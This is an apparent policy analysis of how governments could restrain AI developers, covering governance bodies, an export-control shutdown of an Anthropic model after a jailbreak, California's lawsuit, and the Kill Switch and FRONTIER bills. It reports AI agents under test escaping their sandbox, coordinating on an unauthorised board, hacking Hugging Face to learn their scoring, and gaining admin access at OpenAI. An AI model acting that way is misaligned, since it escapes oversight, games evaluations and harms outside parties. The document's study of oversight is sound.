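If the company went bankrupt but the foundation did not, the foundation would be paid last, along with the other shareholders. It could probably still replace the company's directors during a Chapter 11 case, since courts usually let shareholders do so unless they abuse the right. That would give it some say over who bought the weights, until the judge appointed a trustee or approved a plan that cancelled its shares.

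### What could a state attorney general block?

California requires 21 days' notice, whereas JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns in three days. The wait could be expensive. A developer losing $4 billion a month would lose $2.8 billion in that time, or about $1.1 billion if it stopped training and saved the whole cost of it. A notice that leaves out required information does not count, so a hurried filing could prolong the wait.

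The memorandum gives the attorney general a right to notice but no express veto. To stop a deal, he would have to go to court and argue, for example, that the foundation's directors had breached their duties or sold charitable assets too cheaply. A judge can block a deal temporarily within days, and even the threat of a lawsuit might deter a buyer.

Delaware's attorney general has similar influence. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Her office must also get advance notice of significant governance changes. Her review of the restructuring took more than a year, but OpenAI was not running out of money. In an emergency she would have a strong reason to move faster, because a collapse could make the foundation's shares worthless.

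Officials should contact both attorneys general before a crisis. California could agree to a shorter notice period, since it and OpenAI can end the memorandum by mutual written consent. It might ask for safety conditions in return, especially since it sued OpenAI over its safeguards in November 2026. Senior OpenAI staff must already be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, so the office can ask then how much cash the company has left.

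Both attorneys general also obtained a commitment that the company would follow the principles in OpenAI's charter. If OpenAI ignored its promise in that charter to help a safety-conscious competitor, the attorneys general would have grounds to object.

Attorneys general would have much less influence over Anthropic. Its trust is not a nonprofit that owns the company, and Anthropic has no comparable agreement with California. An attorney general might be able to intervene if a court considered the trust charitable, but that would be an uncertain basis for quickly blocking a rescue.

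### A lawful partner inside the company

These structures could help officials more when a developer is solvent but dangerous. If government testers found that an unreleased OpenAI model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could take the results to Kolter, and his committee could halt the release. Officials would not need a new law or any shares in the company. The company's directors could not lawfully object that the delay would cost too much.

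Kolter can also attend the company's board meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get. In 2008, New York Fed staff hesitated to ask for Lehman's derivatives agreements. A committee chair who already has a developer's safety records could ask difficult questions without alarming anyone outside the company.

Anthropic's trust can't itself stop a release, but it can replace most of the directors, who can. The company must also notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops, who studied its charter as it stood shortly before the listing. The trustees should therefore have a chance to intervene if managers planned to sell a copy of the weights.

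One of those trustees is Ben Bernanke, who ran the Fed in 2008 and later wished that officials had set rules for intervention before the crisis. In Anthropic's announcement of his appointment, he said that AI's effects would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". He knows from experience what a rescue involves, but as a trustee his duty is to the trust's purpose, not to the government.

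A developer's duty to its mission could also save public money when it is short of cash. The developer in the earlier bridge-loan example would need no loan if it stopped training early. Directors of a company with a public purpose can more easily defend stopping, even if it leaves the shares almost worthless.

Critics doubt that these bodies would use their powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the conditions required only two who do not by October 2026. Weissman may be underestimating informal influence, since managers might fix a model to avoid a formal refusal, but officials could not count on that.

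Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees named by October were Bernanke, a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. Unlike Paul Christiano, an earlier trustee, none of them made their name in AI safety research. They would probably need officials' help to judge a disputed test result.

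Others worry that people who control a company without a financial stake in it will use their power too freely. Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's earlier structure with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its independent board clashed with its owner, Unilever, and several American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in total. The law professor Jesse Fried objects that the board could do whatever it wanted, no matter how much it harmed Unilever. OpenAI's independent directors, however, turned out to have too little power.

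### How OpenAI's board lost control in 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and none of the investors had a vote.

Over the weekend investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. By Monday nearly all the employees were threatening to follow him to Microsoft. They had money at stake in a planned sale of some of their shares, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger, but Anthropic was not interested. By Wednesday OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

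The episode is strong evidence that a board can't run an AI developer if its staff and its main supplier of computing both refuse to cooperate. It is weaker evidence that staff would resist a safety order. Fortune cites reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for Altman's removal, but a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that concerns about product safety or security did not cause it. The directors also gave employees very little explanation.

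A safety committee that delayed one release would ask much less of the staff, especially if it showed them the test results. Officials who supported the committee should still expect some employees to leave. Anthropic's employees lose their Class E votes if they join a competitor, but those shares have no monetary value, so the rule would hardly slow a walkout.

The cloud provider would matter more. Before the committee acted, officials should ask the provider to promise to keep the developer's machines running whatever happened to the developer's managers. They should be more careful about asking it not to hire the developer's staff, because agreements between companies not to recruit from each other can break antitrust law. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had no such promise from Microsoft, which supplied the computers that ran ChatGPT and was offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

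## What powers exist now over a solvent developer whose conduct is dangerous?

If OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust declined to stop a dangerous project, officials would need their own power to stop it. In 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline with an export-control letter, the Pentagon barred the company from its contracts, and California sued OpenAI. In all three cases officials relied mainly on laws meant for other purposes. California's safety law for the largest AI developers does not let officials halt dangerous work.

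### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

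The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. The company told the public on July 21.

No federal official had clear power to order OpenAI to stop testing, admit inspectors or hand its models to someone else for safekeeping. The FBI could investigate a break-in, but the main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody appears to have told the AI agents to attack.

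OpenAI even had a say in what outsiders could examine afterwards. Two investigators from METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at its offices. According to Redwood Research, their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. It excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems. That break-in continued after July 13, when nearly all of the investigators' data ended.

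A government shutdown power would probably not have prevented this attack, because officials can't stop something the company hasn't noticed. But such a power could have kept OpenAI from resuming similar tests until someone independent had checked the new precautions.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Five weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had acted quickly against a different developer, Anthropic. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, with Mythos 5 going only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. That Friday, the department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter that took effect immediately.

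Commerce has often used such letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

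People who wilfully break export-control law can go to prison for up to 20 years, so Anthropic had a strong reason to obey at once, even though this meant withdrawing both models from everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about whether there was an emergency. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and called the order a last resort.

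Anthropic replied on June 12 that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws, and had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of tests, reports that in one case Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did nothing to keep the technique from criminals, who could have used a competitor's model.

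Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision in Congress in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account is more convincing because the government has published no technical evidence, although the company had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw.

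The order made the product safer. Anthropic built a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

### How the order ended

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used, stayed offline.

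On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, lend staff to government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government research. No law required these commitments, but in 18 days officials had used an order about foreign access to negotiate something close to a supervision agreement.

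The shutdown was not very expensive for a company of Anthropic's size. Its revenue was about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. If losing the two models had cut daily revenue by a tenth for 18 days, Anthropic would have lost about $230 million. The shutdown also hurt its customers, including organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems.

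### Did export law allow it?

The letter cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Nobody had used that regulation to restrict every foreign person before.

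Whether the law supports the order depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting.

Export controls would apply most easily to model weights, because sending them abroad would look much like exporting other technical information. But customers who send requests to Fable 5 never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not affect them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

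A model's outputs could also count as technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for such a tool and sent them to someone in another country, Commerce could plausibly call that an export. That reading would justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not catch those answers.

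The legal basis for export controls is weakest for remote access, though the June letter rested on the assumption that existing law covers it. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce itself said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the software stays where it is. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

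Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) also asks what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Kessler later said that other departments don't necessarily review is-informed letters as they do licence applications.

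A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, but the government withdrew it within weeks, which probably left the court little to decide. Such lawsuits are difficult anyway because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. A company generally has to show that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. Negotiating will usually be quicker for a developer in Anthropic's position.

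### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials objected that the company was too cautious, which is almost the opposite of the problem considered here. Since 2024, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, and the company refused.

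President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. He relied on two laws that Congress wrote to protect government systems from threats such as spying and sabotage. Two courts have reached opposite results on his use of them.

In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the whole official justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude inside military systems, then backed away from the claim. Lin also found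 that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted 2–1 to uphold the label under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military work that its contracts allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

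On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed what kind of threat it had in mind. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. The full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

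In support of the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military can't let a supplier it depends on decide which lawful operations to support. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but it doesn't explain why contractors should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work. Government lawyers later accepted in court that contractors could still use Claude outside Pentagon projects, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website.

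The label is of little use as a safety tool. It can drive away a developer's customers, but it doesn't stop the developer from training a model, releasing it to the public or storing its weights carelessly.

### California's case against OpenAI

The most direct legal response to the Hugging Face attack came from California. On November 16, almost four months after OpenAI announced the attack, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the foundation that controls it.

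The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment it knew to be flawed, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It describes similar attacks on other organisations' systems, including foreign government databases that held health information. Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The company recently told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

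Bonta's two main legal claims are that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it unreasonably endangers the public, and that OpenAI broke the state's unfair-competition law by misleading people about its precautions. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, fine the company, and make it give up profits from the risky practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

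OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and points to the independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. This fairly describes the wider problem, but it is a weak defence if OpenAI's precautions were worse than it claimed.

The misleading-statements claim looks easier to prove, because a judge can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. The nuisance claim could achieve more, since it concerns the testing itself, but a judge would have to decide how a company should isolate AI agents, with few standards to rely on.

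The case has barely begun. California defendants normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and large nuisance cases can take many years. Local governments in the state sued paint companies over lead paint in 2000 and settled in 2019 for $305 million. Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can grant within weeks, but he would need to show that he was likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than acting.

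Bonta also needs information. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, but those meetings do not oblige the company to hand over its records. The lawsuit lets him demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a company that refuses.

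### Orders under the Defense Production Act

At the February meeting with Anthropic, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Lin noted that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which contradicted the supply-chain label that treated it as a threat.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before its other orders. In March 2020 Donald Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. A manager who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year.

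It is uncertain whether the government could use Title I to demand a version of Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order if it doesn't supply the product requested, or if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that an unrestricted Claude is a product it doesn't supply, and that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are usual terms. The government would reply that the act, which contains neither exception, overrides the department's rules.

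Title I is also a poor fit for a dangerous developer because it makes companies supply things. An official could try to use it indirectly by requiring a cloud provider to give the military first claim on the chips the developer was using for training. A court might accept this if the military really needed the chips, but not if the purpose was plainly to stop the training.

Section 705 of the act, which lets the president demand information from companies, could be more useful. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used it to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, their safety-test results, who held the models' weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the power remains. A president could use it to ask about a model that had never been released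 to customers. The answers would not stop dangerous conduct, but they might help officials judge when to look for another power. All of this depends on Congress renewing the act, which expires on December 11.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions the act among the laws that might apply to AI systems.

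Courts have recently become less willing to read the International Emergency Economic Powers Act broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act did not let the president impose tariffs, even though it lets him "regulate" imports. Blocking a foreign customer's access to a model is much closer than a tariff to what presidents have normally done under the act, so the ruling would not settle whether the act allows it.

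A bigger obstacle is that the act does not let the president restrict the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block Trump's orders against the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's written answers are informational materials too. The government would have a better case for blocking a sale of weights to a foreign company, especially if the weights could be used for cyberattacks.

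The president would also have to identify a foreign threat. He could do so if Chinese spies were about to steal a model, but it would be hard in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where an American company lost control of its own agents.

### Court-appointed monitors and receivers

A judge who found that a developer was breaking the law could appoint someone to monitor it. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case with the federal government and several states, the 2002 judgment set up a committee of three software experts who could read its source code and interview its staff. A similar committee at an AI developer could check test environments and security before dangerous work resumed. But the Microsoft judgment came four years after the lawsuit began in 1998, and the experts could only report violations, not run the company.

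In principle, a state judge could go further and appoint a receiver to take charge of OpenAI's test systems, without any new law. California's unfair-competition law, which Bonta is using against OpenAI, expressly allows a judge to appoint a receiver if that is necessary to prevent the unlawful practice. In his complaint, Bonta has asked for "other equitable relief", which could include a receiver.

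Judges are usually very reluctant to appoint a receiver for a functioning organisation. A federal judge ordered one for medical care in California's prisons in 2005, but only after four years of litigation in which the state repeatedly failed to fix a system where prisoners were dying needlessly. OpenAI would probably have to disobey an injunction before a judge considered a receiver. A receiver limited to the test environment would be easier to justify than one for the whole company.

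### How the powers compare

| Power | Speed | What it can affect | Review | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Hours | Foreign access to weights, and possibly to a running model | Very limited | Until Commerce withdraws it; 18 days in Anthropic's case |
| Supply-chain label | Days | Government contracts | Federal courts, months later | Until the Pentagon or a court cancels it |
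| California's lawsuit | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a final one | Testing, security and public statements | A judge decides before anything happens | As long as the judge orders |
| Title I order | Days | What a developer must supply | Federal courts, usually afterwards | Until the need ends or the act lapses |
| Emergency economic powers | Days | Dealings with foreigners | Federal courts, usually afterwards | One year, renewable |
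| Monitor or receiver | Usually years | Management, and possibly custody of weights | The judge supervises throughout | Until the judge ends it |

The federal powers in the table can take effect within days, but they mostly concern a developer's dealings with foreigners or the government. Only the state lawsuit, and any monitor or receiver appointed through it, could directly change how OpenAI tests its models. No president or agency clearly has the power to order such changes within days. The president can't simply seize the company either, under the Supreme Court's 1952 steel decision.

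A model that a developer uses only internally is the hardest for officials to reach. It could be more dangerous than any model on sale, since it may have fewer safeguards and may be helping to build its successor.

The export letter applied inside Anthropic because it covered the company's foreign employees. If Commerce sent a similar letter about an internal model, the developer would have to take its foreign employees off the project, which could slow it considerably. But American citizens and permanent residents could continue the work, and so could the model's own agents, because they are not foreign nationals. The letter might make the work less safe if it removed people responsible for security.

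California's suit fits better, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests and the complaint is mainly about how OpenAI conducts its tests. A judge could forbid particular experiments until outside experts had approved the precautions. But Bonta could point to a public attack. If a developer had caused no visible harm, an attorney general might not know that its model existed, and would struggle to convince a judge that the model was an immediate danger.

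### Acting fast and the fear of retaliation

Officials have good reason to want a power that works within hours. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about 60 hours, and a thief could copy a model's weights in much less time. Wrongly waiting could also do more lasting harm than wrongly acting. A mistaken 18-day suspension loses the company some revenue and leaves its customers without a service, but if somebody steals the weights while officials wait, the theft may be irreversible.

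That argument supports a brief order much better than an indefinite one. It is also weaker when attackers can already get the model's abilities elsewhere, which Anthropic said was the case with the Fable 5 jailbreak.

The main argument against giving officials such a power is that they may use it on companies they dislike. Lin found that officials had already done this to Anthropic with the supply-chain label. When the export order came less than four months later, Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

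Other evidence suggests that the export order was not simply revenge. The warning came from Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and would gain nothing from hurting it. Commerce withdrew the order once Anthropic had improved its filter. On June 26 another developer said it was releasing its newest models to a small group of partners first at the government's request, so officials were paying attention to other companies too. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but according to Sacks, officials had asked it first.

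Officials probably had mixed motives, and a private letter makes it almost impossible for outsiders to tell. If Commerce had published its test results and explained what would get the order lifted, Congress could have judged whether another company in the same position would have been treated the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself argued that month that government should be able to block dangerous models, provided there were protections against favouritism.

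Courts offer some protection, but it comes late. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the supply-chain label while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. Lin's ruling came about six months after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic is rich enough to survive six months of penalties, but a smaller developer might give in long before a court ruled in its favor.

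### Is this how officials stretched the law in 2008?

In 2008 Treasury decided that General Motors could count as a financial institution, and in 2026 Commerce decided that answering a foreigner's question could count as an export. Each department applied a broad word in an existing law to a problem that Congress had not been thinking about. Both disputes ended before a court made a final ruling on the department's interpretation.

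The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring called the 2008 approach "regulation by deal." Officials negotiated with one firm at a time instead of writing general rules, and found legal authority to fit each bargain. The phrase also fits June 2026, because Anthropic got its models back after making promises that apply to no other developer.

But General Motors and AIG accepted harsh terms because they needed public money, while Anthropic needed nothing from the government until the government shut off its product. A company can refuse a loan, at least in theory, but disobeying an export order is a crime. Officials should therefore need clearer authority when they stretch a law to punish or forbid something than when they stretch one to offer help. The 2008 rescues also received more scrutiny afterwards, because Congress set up an oversight panel and a special inspector general for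 the rescue fund, whereas Commerce doesn't normally publish its is-informed letters.

Philip Wallach was more willing to forgive improvisation early in the 2008 crisis than later. By that standard, the June order is easier to excuse than a second one would be. In July, when a Republican congressman asked about spending more on enforcement than on writing rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the government's voluntary testing programme. That threat means the programme isn't entirely voluntary, and developers still can't look up what would lead officials to act on it.

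This uncertainty could make dangerous conduct harder to find. Officials knew about the Fable 5 jailbreak because Amazon reported it, and Bonta knows about the 80 losses of control because OpenAI admitted them. If companies expect a report to lead to unpredictable punishment, they will have good reason not to report the next incident.

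## What would the proposed federal laws add?

Congress is considering several bills that would let officials stop a developer's dangerous work even if the company has plenty of money. Officials can already order a profitable bank to stop an unsafe practice, and they can remove the people responsible and sometimes take over the bank. The AI bills include only some of these powers.

### How regulators deal with an unsafe bank that has plenty of money

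Bank regulators begin with inspections. Federal law requires a full examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have permanently assigned examiners. Examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 and usually ask it confidentially to fix any problems.

A bank regulator can issue a cease-and-desist order if it shows that a bank broke the law or engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice". It doesn't have to show that the bank is losing money. The bank can demand a hearing, though most banks agree to the order without one. If waiting could seriously weaken the bank or harm depositors, the regulator can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to block it.

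In February 2018 the Fed used an order of this kind against Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened millions of accounts customers had not asked for. The bank had made more than $20 billion in profit the year before. The Fed barred it from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its management, and announced that the bank would replace four directors. The limit lasted until June 2025. Customers kept their accounts. A similar order could cap the computing power an AI developer uses for training without limiting inference.

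Regulators can also remove a bank's managers and ban them from the industry. To do so, they must prove misconduct, a resulting harm or personal gain, and either dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

Under a system called prompt corrective action, regulators must become stricter as a bank's capital shrinks. When its equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, they must normally put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days. This means they can take over a bank before it is insolvent.

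Regulators can take over a bank for reasons unrelated to its capital, including hiding records from examiners, wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order, and a conviction for money laundering. They rarely take over a solvent bank. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to a conspiracy that included money laundering, regulators capped the growth of its American business but left its owners in control.

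These powers help only if officials use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers companies that offer other people an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic easily qualify, but the bill would not cover a developer that had not yet sold anything.

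A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

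- An AI system sabotages an instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and activity records, and notify users where possible. The department then checks that the company has complied, visiting the site if necessary.

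Suppose the department orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask it to reconsider, but the system must stay off in the meantime. If the company asks at the deadline, the department has until the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

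A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the largest fine would take about 11 percent of it. If a shutdown would cost the company more than that, it might prefer to pay the fine. The Justice Department could also ask a judge to order compliance, which would be much harder to ignore.

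The Kill Switch Act's main weakness is that officials have to wait for an incident. If government testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Act would not let officials act on that result alone. A bank regulator, by contrast, can stop a dangerous practice before anyone loses money.

### Would the act cover an escape during testing?

The bill was partly a response to OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover that attack. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and the bill counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion has a good reason. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, often by provoking it into sabotage or deception, and they would do so less if each success could lead to a shutdown.

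Officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment", a description that does not fit another company's servers well. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define.

The bill might also not cover unreleased models. It defines a covered company by the technology it offers to others, so OpenAI could argue that an experimental model it had never offered to anyone was outside the law.

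Lieu probably wants the bill to cover such attacks, since he cites unauthorised hacks by AI models as a reason to pass it quickly (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But a court would start with the words of the law. Congress could settle the question by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system reaches an outside computer without permission, and by expressly covering unreleased models.

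### The FRONTIER Act

A broader U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let officials act before an incident. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. They took its main provisions from a much longer discussion draft they had released seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Its emergency powers would cover any company that has started training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, whatever its revenue, so a developer would remain covered even if it lost all its customers. The largest developers would also have to let licensed outside organisations assess their precautions at least every six months, including for models they use only internally.

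The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an AI system committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or a model evading control.

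If the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses by April 15 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

Courts could hear constitutional objections at any point, but could not review the order on other grounds until it became final. The developer might therefore have to wait more than six weeks to ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough, whereas a bank can challenge a temporary order straight away.

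In other ways, the bill would give developers more protection than they have now. Every order would have to explain the danger and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and publish any final order. As Anthropic describes it, the June export-control letter would not have met these standards.

The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Fable 5 jailbreak probably fell well short of the bill's threshold, if Anthropic's account is right. But an official could try to avoid the bill by giving a different reason, such as keeping the technology from foreigners.

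The FRONTIER Act deals with escapes better than the Kill Switch Act does. It would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, with no general exception for tests, whereas the Kill Switch Act allows 15 days. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, officials could restrict similar tests if they could show that the next escape might cause a catastrophe. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored the bill, wanted clearer rules, and after the attack he proposed adding language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

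An order would also bind the developer's successors and normally apply to modified versions of the model, so a buyer who acquired the weights in bankruptcy usually could not escape it by retraining them slightly. Anyone who wilfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years, and the company could owe $10 million a day.

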